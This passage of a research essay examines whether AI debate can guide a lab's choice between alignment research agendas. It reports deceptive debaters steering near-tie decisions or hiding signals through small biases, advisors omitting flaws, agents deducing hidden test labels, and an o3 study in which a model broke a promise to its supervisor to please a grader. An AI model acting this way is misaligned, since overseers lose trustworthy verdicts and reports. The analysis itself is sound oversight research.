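| Replication | Months to years | A finding holds up but is no use to anyone |
| Citations | Years | Fashionable or mistaken work also attracts attention |

The quickest signals tend to be the easiest to inflate. Anthropic's agents scored close to the maximum on their benchmark, but one of their best methods brought no significant improvement in production training. Replication is harder to fake, but it shows only that a result is true, which is a small part of what a funder wants to know. Studies of peer review often compare reviewers' scores with citations, although both are only proxies for the value of the research.

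Online platforms have a lot of experience with late feedback. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 of them. Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting three days to three months, although they care about results over quarters or years. Participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In a review of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

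This is encouraging, though two months isn't very long and there are exceptions. Facebook switched off several quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues also say that simple short-run measures may fail for radical changes to a product. A new research agenda looks more like a radical change than a tweak to a ranking algorithm.

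Economists have a formal method for combining early signals. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a case where an experiment records short-term results but not the long-term outcome, while older data record both but not who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

1. Use the older data to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term results. The prediction is the surrogate index.
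2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index of people who received the treatment with that of people who didn't.

Smaller classes might raise mathematics scores by two points and reading scores by one. If older data link each mathematics point to a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each reading point to a rise of 1 percentage point, the estimated effect on graduation is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tested this method on a job-training programme in California. Estimates from six quarters of data were close to the programme's actual effects over nine years.

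The method requires a fair comparison between treated and untreated people, and the link between early results and the long-term outcome must be the same in both datasets. It also requires surrogacy, which means that once the early results are known, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the long-term outcome. Any effect of the treatment on that outcome must therefore show up in the early results. The two datasets described are not enough to test this assumption.

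For the two agendas, surrogacy would mean that if A and B had equally good early results, they would have the same expected long-run value. The debater for B denies this, arguing that B's value won't show up early. An index can't settle that dispute because using one presupposes surrogacy. It might help with choices between similar projects if there were a record of how such projects turned out. Athey and colleagues would like to see a library of tested indices. But Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have enough long-run experiments to learn good surrogates from, and AI laboratories have far fewer such experiments.

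Goodhart's law adds another problem, which starts with selecting proposals by score. Suppose each proposal's score is its true value plus an error, where value and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If a laboratory picks the highest-scoring of 100 proposals, error accounts on average for half of the winner's score advantage over the average proposal. The score is still useful, because the winner's true value is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the proposal with the highest true value.

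An error in the feedback does more harm once someone can exploit it directly. The agents that deduced hidden test labels raised their scores without improving their methods. Debaters can likewise win with arguments that the judge overrates, unless the opponent exposes the weakness and the judge recognises it.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

When an outcome won't be known in time to score a forecast, another person's forecast can be used instead. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed such a market in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Participants arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The final forecast is then treated as the truth, and earlier participants earn money if they moved the market towards it. The last few receive a flat fee,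 because they might otherwise profit from misleading whoever came last.

With q₀ as the previous forecast, q as the participant's own and r as the final one, the payment is:

r × ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀))

Suppose a market is forecasting whether B's theory will hold for much stronger models. Someone who moves the forecast from 50 to 70 percent earns 0.17 if the market closes at 80 percent and loses 0.09 if it closes at 50 percent.

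Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. The proof assumes that participants are rational, start from the same prior beliefs and hold evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed. Alignment researchers read the same papers, and copies of one AI model share nearly everything. If the participants all make the same mistake, the final forecast will contain it, and the market will pay people for repeating it. Someone who knows better loses money unless they can persuade later participants.

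Srinivasan and colleagues say their design still needs empirical tests. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on scientific replications that the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were running late. That market is not evidence for the method, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results.

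Reciprocal scoring has been tested more. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing accurate forecasters into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. In a randomised experiment with 1,284 people and questions that resolved within weeks, some participants earned prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of top forecasters and others for matching the real outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than people who were not rewarded for accuracy.

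Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams worked separately, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the true number was about 379,000. The ranking could still be right, and some later studies supported parts of it. But because the teams are scored on how well they agree with each other, they can earn good scores even when both of their forecasts are far too low.

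Forecasters scored on agreement can also do well without effort, for example if they all submit the first number that a web search turns up. Karger and colleagues argue that this breaks down if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and expect anyone else who works hard to reach the same answer. But alignment experts don't reach the same answer, and two copies of one AI system might agree without doing any work. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends using such scores to supplement questions with objective answers, which seems safer.

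### Claims that resolve within months

Many strategic judgements that are hard to check when someone makes them are easy to check six months later. A strategy memo might include predictions that a competitor will release a model by the summer, that a new test will catch cheating that the old one missed, or that three engineers can finish a tool by March. A laboratory could ask its debaters for such predictions, record them and give part of the reward when they resolve. One agenda decision might produce ten checkable claims, which would make the feedback quicker and less sparse, although claims that rest on the same assumption would provide less feedback than independent ones.

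*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* says that high-level strategy gets "sparse or absent feedback from reality", but suggests that it may still be easier to train than philosophical judgement, partly because it is continuous with smaller strategic tasks. Kahneman and Klein's account of uneven expertise gives a reason to doubt this, since skill at six-month predictions may not extend to ten-year ones. But a judge still has good reason to distrust a debater whose short-term predictions keep failing.

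The approach suits agenda A much better than agenda B. After six months, A's team will have counts of cheating on tests that the models couldn't recognise. B's team may have a few theorems about toy models, and experts may disagree about what the theorems mean as much as they did at the start. Even if every prediction in the winning case comes true, the laboratory learns only that the debater described the funded agenda accurately, not what the other agenda would have produced.

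## What debate theory guarantees for questions of research strategy

Real outcomes come too late to train debaters, so the rules of a debate would ideally make honest arguments win without that feedback. Theorists have proved that some rules do this, under assumptions that have become more realistic since 2018. But most of the proofs define a correct answer as the one people would reach after checking every step. At best, then, a research director would get the conclusion they would reach with unlimited time, which could still be false.

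### Debaters with unlimited and limited computing power

The first theorem, by Irving and colleagues, concerns a judge who can do only quick calculations and so, alone, can answer only easy questions. With one adviser, the judge can also check answers that come with a short proof. With a long enough debate between perfect players, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

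Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below a billion. Alice gives a total and separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and he may have to count the primes to find out. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only".

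*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for a narrower set of problems. Under its rules, the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent's is unlimited. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the argument gets longer, so a person could assess a long legal contract by judging a few of its sentences. But the debater must write out the complete argument in steps that people could check. This is feasible for a contract, but a complete argument for a research agenda would have to include every consideration that a sensible funder might weigh.

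The result also gives a theoretical reason to prefer debate to consultancy. Some of the most powerful theorems about a single AI system convincing a weak checker fail when the checker relies on human judgement, because nobody can write that judgement down as a program. Competition between two systems avoids this problem. However, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites a 2026 proof by Liyan Chen, Kalai and Xi that one system is enough when the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the judgements.

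A fixed number of judgements can still be large. People disagree on hard questions, so the judge must sample a disputed judgement many times, and the number of samples grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to such judgements. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate the protocol with constants that imply tens of millions of samples even at modest sensitivity. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, but a laboratory choosing an agenda might have only ten experts to ask. The paper's main concern, however, is that a correct verdict leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present. Reading time may be less of a problem, since *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) suggests that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate, even on a complex question.

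### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out if they split a claim into parts and argue about only one of them. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes described a serious problem with this in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one means factoring the number, which is so hard that RSA encryption relies on it. Alice's opponent, Bob, knows that the argument is wrong but can't say where, so he loses.

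This is an obfuscated argument, a kind that also came up in Barnes's experiments with human debaters. An experienced researcher may similarly suspect that a long argument for a research agenda is wrong without being able to identify the faulty step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to pick a part where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice can't reliably find a large error in those estimates, so she gains almost nothing from her flawed argument.

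The proof shows that Bob can always find good enough estimates without much more computing power than Alice, provided that each split has only a few parts. In the proof, each extra part multiplies Bob's work by about eight. The guarantee also has three limits that matter for research decisions:

- It holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a single large decision wrong.
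- Bob must adapt to Alice's strategy after she has settled on it. In training, this means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.
- The debaters must have similar knowledge and ability. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving said that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

Barnes praised the technical work there but didn't think it solved the original examples. The difficulty had always been telling honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and a protocol can be safe without doing that if it rejects both.

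### Conclusions that survive a few errors

An honest Alice can win under the 2025 rules only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't easily overturn the conclusion. More exactly, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of flipping, so a low ρ means a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised this definition in July 2026 to correct an error in their main theorem. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues also depends on a stability assumption.

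*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives a protocol that covers the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one part at random, using probabilities calculated from how the conclusion depends on the parts, and the debate continues on that part. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does.

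To see why sensitivity matters, suppose Alice argues that most theories of toy models have carried over to real systems, claiming 66 successes out of 99. If most of the theories actually failed, at least 17 of those 66 successes must be false, so a random check finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Ten checks would find at least one false success about 95 percent of the time. If she claims only 50 successes out of 99, a single false one overturns the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The value of ρ is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

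The chance of catching a false answer falls with each level at which debaters split claims. With three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in ρ³ chance of catching one. At ρ = 4 that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95 percent chance of catching it. At ρ = 50 it is 1 in 125,000. The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can only collect human judgements and can't examine how people make them.

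Training may not produce honest debaters even when the rules reward honesty. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who don't know the judge's standards and learn only from verdicts. In one constructed example, competing debaters gave wrong answers half the time, while cooperating debaters made at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also proved that a few wrong verdicts can cause several times as many wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, a learner's error rate can settle near the error rate of its feedback. These are worst cases, but a judge of research strategy will probably give more than a few wrong verdicts.

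### Splitting the choice between the two agendas

Agenda A reduces cheating on programming tests, while agenda B develops a theory of when today's training methods will work on much stronger models. A debater who claims that B is the better use of the year might split the claim as follows.

| Subclaim | What could settle it | Can the director check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Much of A's progress comes from models recognising the tests | Unmarked tests hidden among ordinary work | Yes |
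| The theorems B's team has already proved are correct | A proof checker or an independent mathematician | Yes |
| B's team can produce a usable theory within the year | The team's record, and then a forecast | Partly |
| The theory will hold for much stronger models | Models that don't exist yet | No |
| The laboratory would change its training methods because of the theory | Questions to the people who train the models | Partly |
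| A chance of a large benefit later is worth more than a modest one now | Nothing, because it is a value judgement | No |

Suppose the director values a year of A at 10 points and a theory that holds up and gets used at 100. The director estimates a 50 percent chance that B's team produces the theory, a 40 percent chance that the theory holds for stronger models, and a 60 percent chance that the laboratory uses it. B is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 12 points, more than A. If the theory's chance of holding is 30 percent instead, B is worth 9 points, less than A.

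The verdict changes if this probability crosses one in three, and nobody can estimate it precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that. Distinguishing a 40 percent success rate from a 30 percent one would take about 170 comparable theories, by the statistical standards used earlier to judge a supervisor's skill. If all three estimates were off by five percentage points, B could be anywhere from 8.7 to 16.1 points.

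A debate could still help by settling one of the checkable points. If hidden tests showed that half of A's progress was not real, A would be worth 5 points, and B would be the better choice as long as its theory had more than a one in six chance of holding. A director unsure whether that chance was 30 or 40 percent would no longer need to decide between the two estimates.

The theorems cover the fuzzy subclaims less well. They assume that an honest Alice can answer every part correctly, but there may be no AI system that knows whether B's theory will hold for models that nobody has built. They also take the final human judgement as given, so even a debate that works perfectly passes the director's biases on to the verdict. Irving acknowledged this problem when asked about biased judges, noting that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research and that "people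 love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

The protocols also reject any argument that is too sensitive, even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since the system merely receives less reward for an honest answer. But if the protocol rejects the case for B, the laboratory funds A.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

A debater can make a sensitive argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a stable version exists if each human judgement in the argument has enough independent support, with the majority deciding. However, it is hard to know whether the support is independent.

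Suppose ten studies all favour agenda A. Each study would favour A with probability 0.8 if A is better and 0.4 if B is better, so each one doubles the odds on A. If the studies are independent, together they favour A by

(0.8 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten assume that less cheating on tests means less cheating in real use, and that there is a 30 percent chance this is false. If it is false, each study favours A with probability 0.8 whichever agenda is better. The probability that all ten favour A is still 0.8¹⁰ if A is better, but if B is better it becomes 0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.8¹⁰. The ratio is

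0.8¹⁰ ÷ (0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 to 1.

A director who started with even odds should be about 77 percent confident in A, not 99.9 percent. More studies of the same kind would hardly help, because the first five already bring the ratio to 3.1 and it can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.33.

Checking the studies one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, since each could be carefully done and correctly reported. A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, makes the same point about majority votes, arguing that adding more evidence doesn't change the failure rate if a shared blind spot makes all the evidence fail together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can't establish that the evidence is independent just by answering the individual questions, and also needs to know how the evidence arose.

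An opponent who spots the shared assumption could therefore do more good than one who attacks the studies separately. If further tests cut the chance that the assumption is false from 30 percent to 1 percent, the same ten studies would favour A by about 91 to 1. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that some dependencies appear only when three or more papers are considered together. Letting an AI system select a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the director would have to trust the selection.

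### When easier parts lead to a better verdict

Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. This is a reasonable defence of decomposition, but whether it holds also depends on what the opponent knows. Suppose the director would judge the choice between A and B correctly 60 percent of the time, and each of five subclaims correctly 85 percent of the time, with independent errors. B is better only if all five subclaims are true. If the opponent can find any false subclaim but can't predict the director's mistakes, the director has to judge only one subclaim and is right 85 percent of the time, a large improvement over 60 percent.

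The result is worse if the opponent can predict the director's mistakes, because it can then attack a true subclaim that the director will wrongly reject. The director then accepts a sound case for B only if they would judge all five subclaims correctly, which has a probability of 0.85⁵, or 44 percent. Obfuscation causes the opposite error. If one subclaim is false and the opponent has to guess which, the director rejects the bad case only 29 percent of the time. In both situations the director would have done better to judge the whole question directly, even though each subclaim was easier to judge.

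Researchers could test this on questions that have known answers but are hard for the judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, or finished research projects that are too recent to be in an AI model's training data. Researchers could measure the accuracy of people's direct judgements of the whole question, their judgements of each part, and the verdict after a debate. The test would need to include some questions whose evidence has hidden shared assumptions, and some debaters who try to exploit the judge. If the debate verdicts were still clearly more accurate than the direct judgements, that would be good evidence for the defenders' reply.

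Barnes wants debate experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, which is a much higher bar than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Irving thinks most debate experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments at all.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety case, proposed a test closer to research taste. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, while the judge doesn't, and they argue about whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. Checking the mathematics isn't enough, because a dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct. The judge has to decide which proof a textbook author would find natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for such a question.

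## How debaters could steer a research agenda

Even if every debate produced a defensible verdict, a laboratory's research could still drift, because decisions that each stand up to scrutiny can together favour one agenda more than anybody intended. Someone who reopens a wrong decision can in principle find the mistake, but with this kind of steering no single decision contains a mistake to find. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues concede in a footnote to their debate safety case that a debate over whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but misleading. They add that developers may need other methods to catch "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors".

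### Forty decisions without a wrong verdict

Suppose a laboratory makes 40 funding decisions, each between a project from agenda A (the work on cheating) and one from agenda B (the theory). In 20 of these, one project is clearly better, and it comes from A 10 times and from B 10 times. In the other 20, the projects are so close that a well-informed director could reasonably choose either. If the close decisions split evenly, each agenda gets 20 projects, but if they all go to A, it gets 30, which is 75 percent of the total instead of 50. Even then, an auditor could review any single decision and find nothing wrong with it.

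Even if the projects in a near-tie are equally good, the choice between them matters when the value of the research depends on the mix. If B's team needs 15 projects to turn its theorems into a usable theory, getting 10 instead of 20 leaves it short. The choice also matters if the projects differ in some way that the judge overlooks. For example, B's projects might be more likely to reveal that the debaters themselves are unsafe.

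A laboratory that recorded its near-ties would notice if all 20 went to A, since fair coin flips would do that about once in a million times. A milder tilt is harder to detect. If 14 of the 20 went to A, its share would be 60 percent, and chance alone would give A at least 14 about 6 percent of the time. A lopsided record can also be innocent, for example if one of the director's reasonable beliefs settled most of the near-ties. The example shows how large the drift could get, but not how often it happens. Experiments that score each verdict against a known answer wouldn't detect steering.

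### Where debaters have room to choose

A project can't win a debate unless someone proposes it. If AI systems write the proposals, the range of options may be narrow. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, found that different models often gave similar answers to open-ended questions.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the evidence for convergence weaker than it looked. The original study counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but 20 to 32 percent of answers that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold because they answered the same question. Some convergence remained, since the original study's pairs passed two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers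 included a river, though many rarer comparisons also appeared. Asking for variety in the prompt helped. Neither study has a human baseline, and metaphors are very different from research proposals. But the ideas that Claude wrote in advance for Anthropic's automated researchers also clustered around a few approaches, so a director has some reason to ask people for options too.

Once the options are fixed, debaters choose which true points to raise. A debater for A might win by showing that A's tests are well designed or that B's team missed its last two deadlines. Both points may be true and relevant, but the one about deadlines also lowers the director's opinion of B's team, which could affect the next debate.

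Both debaters may leave out the same thing. If A and B both assume that next year's models will resemble this year's, neither debater gains much by questioning that assumption. When the arguments are evenly balanced, something minor decides the debate, such as a phrase the judge happens to like. If it favours the same agenda each time, the decisions in these near-ties add up, as they did in the example.

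### Honest arguments with a second purpose

Holland and colleagues have a mathematical model of a debater who wins honestly while also pursuing something else. The debater has a task objective, Φ, which is to win the debate, and a latent objective, Ψ, which is some other effect of its arguments. It tries to maximise

Φ + λ × Ψ,

where λ is the weight it puts on the latent objective. It considers only strategies that keep its chance of winning above a set level. If just one strategy met that standard, the debater would have no freedom to pursue anything else. The risk arises because many strategies usually do.

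Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater proves that it is, but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms an opinion about the cause, which nobody debated.

The theorems cover a much narrower case than hints. One debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation and shifts every report slightly, in a direction that depends on a hidden fact. The opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts barely affect the debater's chance of winning, while the information they reveal about the hidden fact builds up over the steps.

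The theorem covers only tiny shifts, up to about 0.04 percentage points if the conclusion is as insensitive to errors as the theorem allows. The information revealed grows roughly with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so shifts of that size would take millions of steps to reveal much. A debater could presumably convey far more in a paragraph by choosing which facts to mention, but the theorems don't cover that.

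As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a steady bias doesn't, so a window of 100 steps can expose a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one a single step can expose. With a long enough window, an honest debater with a correct claim wins at least 60 percent of the time, and a steadily biased debater wins less than 1 percent of the time. The judge has to do more checking, and the guarantee covers only the steady kind of bias in the model. Holland and colleagues ran no experiments.

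A laboratory could copy the idea by reviewing decisions in batches. A reviewer who looked at all 20 near-ties together would see that every one had gone to A, a pattern that can't be seen by reviewing a single decision.

### Randomising among equally good answers

When many answers score about equally well, a misaligned AI system can choose among them to serve its own aim over many questions. Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025) and ask how to prevent it. In their example, a system advises researchers on which experiments to prioritise. A deceptive system might give sound advice every time while systematically failing to mention things the researchers have overlooked.

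If the system chose at random among the good answers, it couldn't favour its own aim. But rewarding variety as such doesn't achieve this. A system that writes code could endlessly vary the names of its variables and leave every security hole in place. Pfau and Irving therefore propose a game between two AI players:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice, who can't see the test, gives her answer.
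3. If the test doesn't flag her answer, Alice wins.
4. If the test does flag it, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and that the test doesn't flag.

If Alice recommends agenda A in every near-tie, Bob can beat her by choosing a test that flags recommendations for A and then offering the equally good project from B. To avoid this, she has to vary her recommendations in near-ties. In a clear decision, Bob has no equally good alternative to offer, so Alice can safely recommend the better project. In the 40-decision example, this would keep A's share close to 50 percent.

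The argument for safety depends on what Pfau and Irving call the symmetric-solutions assumption, which is that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar visible score. For instance, for all advice that omits a flaw in an experiment, there would be similar advice that mentions it. If the players also have unlimited computing power, Alice chooses uniformly at random among the high-scoring answers, and at least half of her answers are good. Without the assumption, randomness may not help much. If nine in ten high-scoring answers omit the flaw, a random choice omits it 90 percent of the time.

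Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood Research's account of deferring to AI systems, thought the proposal was going in the wrong direction. If Bob can choose a test that flags harmful answers, he can also choose one that flags harmless answers. Alice might then have to give harmful answers some of the time, even if she would otherwise have given none. Greenblatt saw no way to reduce harmful answers from half the time to almost never.

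Pfau and Irving replied that most possible tests have nothing to do with safety. For example, a test might check whether a proposal draws on a particular paper, which a helpful Alice can vary without hurting anyone. A harmful Alice would have to spread her answers over many different harmful aims, so she would struggle to pursue any one of them across many questions. They conceded that making harm rare overall requires a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden flaws in code. That limitation matters less for near-ties between agendas, where it is enough to stop Alice from steadily advancing any one harmful aim.

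Greenblatt preferred to train the system to stay close to what a person would do next. The objection in reply was that this could limit the system to roughly human ability and would require a steady supply of human examples, though it might be a useful addition. A system that imitated people's research priorities would also keep favouring the agendas they already favour too much. Pfau and Irving suggested testing their game on a model that had learned to write vulnerable code, to see whether its rate of vulnerabilities fell back to normal, but they reported no results.

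A director can use the same idea without training anything, by flipping a coin whenever a debate ends in a near-tie. Over 20 near-ties, A would get between 15 and 25 of the 40 projects about 99 percent of the time. The laboratory would give up little and would also get a small randomised comparison between agendas. Debaters could still influence which decisions look like near-ties, and projects that nobody proposed would still be left out.

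### Steering that nobody intends

Two debaters with no hidden aims can still push research in one direction if they share the same blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

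p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4 percent of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent.

Using more accurate models as debaters would do more good than the obvious remedy of using models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, the shared false acceptance rate rose slightly.

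A laboratory can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they share an error. But if both consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, the laboratory won't detect the error this way. This is probably more worrying for research strategy, since two debaters could share a coherent but mistaken view of the field.

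These were simple factual claims, and the models didn't debate them. Forecasts are closer to what a research director needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

In a formal model, Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, calculates how much a debate gains from differences in knowledge. If K is the best score the stronger debater could reach alone, and η measures the useful knowledge that only the other has, the gain is

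√(K² + η²) − K.

With K = 0.8, the gain is about 0.006 when η is 0.1 and about 0.094 when η is 0.4. In the model, debate adds nothing when the debaters know exactly the same things (η = 0), but this result assumes that a single system would already give its best answer. A copy with identical knowledge can still be useful if its reward gives it a reason to reveal what the other copy is hiding, though it can't reveal what neither of them knows.

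Training can also teach debaters to please whoever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then received a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

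The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, this was a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short programming exercises, which are very different from long research projects.

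If the judge grading a debate slightly prefers proposals with a clear measure of progress, projects that debaters can't present as having one will lose close debates, even if no debater cares which agenda wins.

Debate may reduce the problem compared with other kinds of training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an AI judge's accuracy collapsed under ordinary training on its scores, as the model learned to exploit the judge, but held up under debate. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a study in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. It is still unknown whether the benefit extends to questions without a checkable answer. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for near-ties, because a judge can be fully accurate and still favour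 one agenda.

### When an opponent would expose an omission

Defenders of debate can reply that an opponent will point out whatever a debater leaves out. Economists have studied this idea for decades, and it holds under some conditions. In one model in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), two parties want opposite decisions, both know the truth, and either can prove it at no cost. If the truth favours one party, that party proves it, so the decision-maker chooses correctly. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that when one side's gain is the other's loss, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone reveals everything. It also cites other settings in which competition reduces disclosure.

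Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, this positive result requires that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

Debates about research agendas can easily break that condition. Suppose a third agenda, C, is better than both A and B. Neither the debater for A nor the debater for B has a reason to mention it, even though their interests are completely opposed on the question they were given. They also have no reason to expose a flaw that A and B share, since doing so gives neither side an advantage. Adding the answer "neither of these" would give somebody a reason to mention C, provided that one of the debaters knows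 about it.

An opponent must also prove that the omission matters, which it often can't do for claims about future models. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) acknowledges that its experiments had not shown that debate brings out everything the debaters know, even though the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see.

The judge also has to use the objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that an AI critic helped on coding and logic tasks only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five model pairs met both conditions. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit over a single independent critique, so a director might get most of the benefit by asking one capable outsider what both debaters have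 missed.

One commenter on *Unexploitable search* argued that its example of omitted advice is really a case of poor performance. A judge comparing two pieces of advice should prefer the one that mentions an overlooked problem, as long as the judge can recognise the problem once someone explains it. This is a good reason to expect debate to catch many omissions. The reply cited problems that are hard to explain and harm that builds up over several steps, when nobody reviewing one step can take in all the others.

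The drift in the 40 decisions is harm of that kind. An opponent rewarded only for the current debate has no reason to bring up the other 39 decisions. A laboratory could give it a reason by holding a separate debate every few months on whether the decisions as a whole lean too far towards one agenda. The director could count the near-ties and check who had proposed each project, but would find it much harder to judge whether the lean was justified.

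## Experiments with AI debate, from quiz questions to research ideas

The judge in the 40-decision example never got a clear case wrong, but real judges do, and researchers have measured how often debate prevents these mistakes. A few of their experiments use matters of opinion or research ideas instead of questions with a known answer, so their results show only what the judge preferred.

### Reading tests with a hidden text

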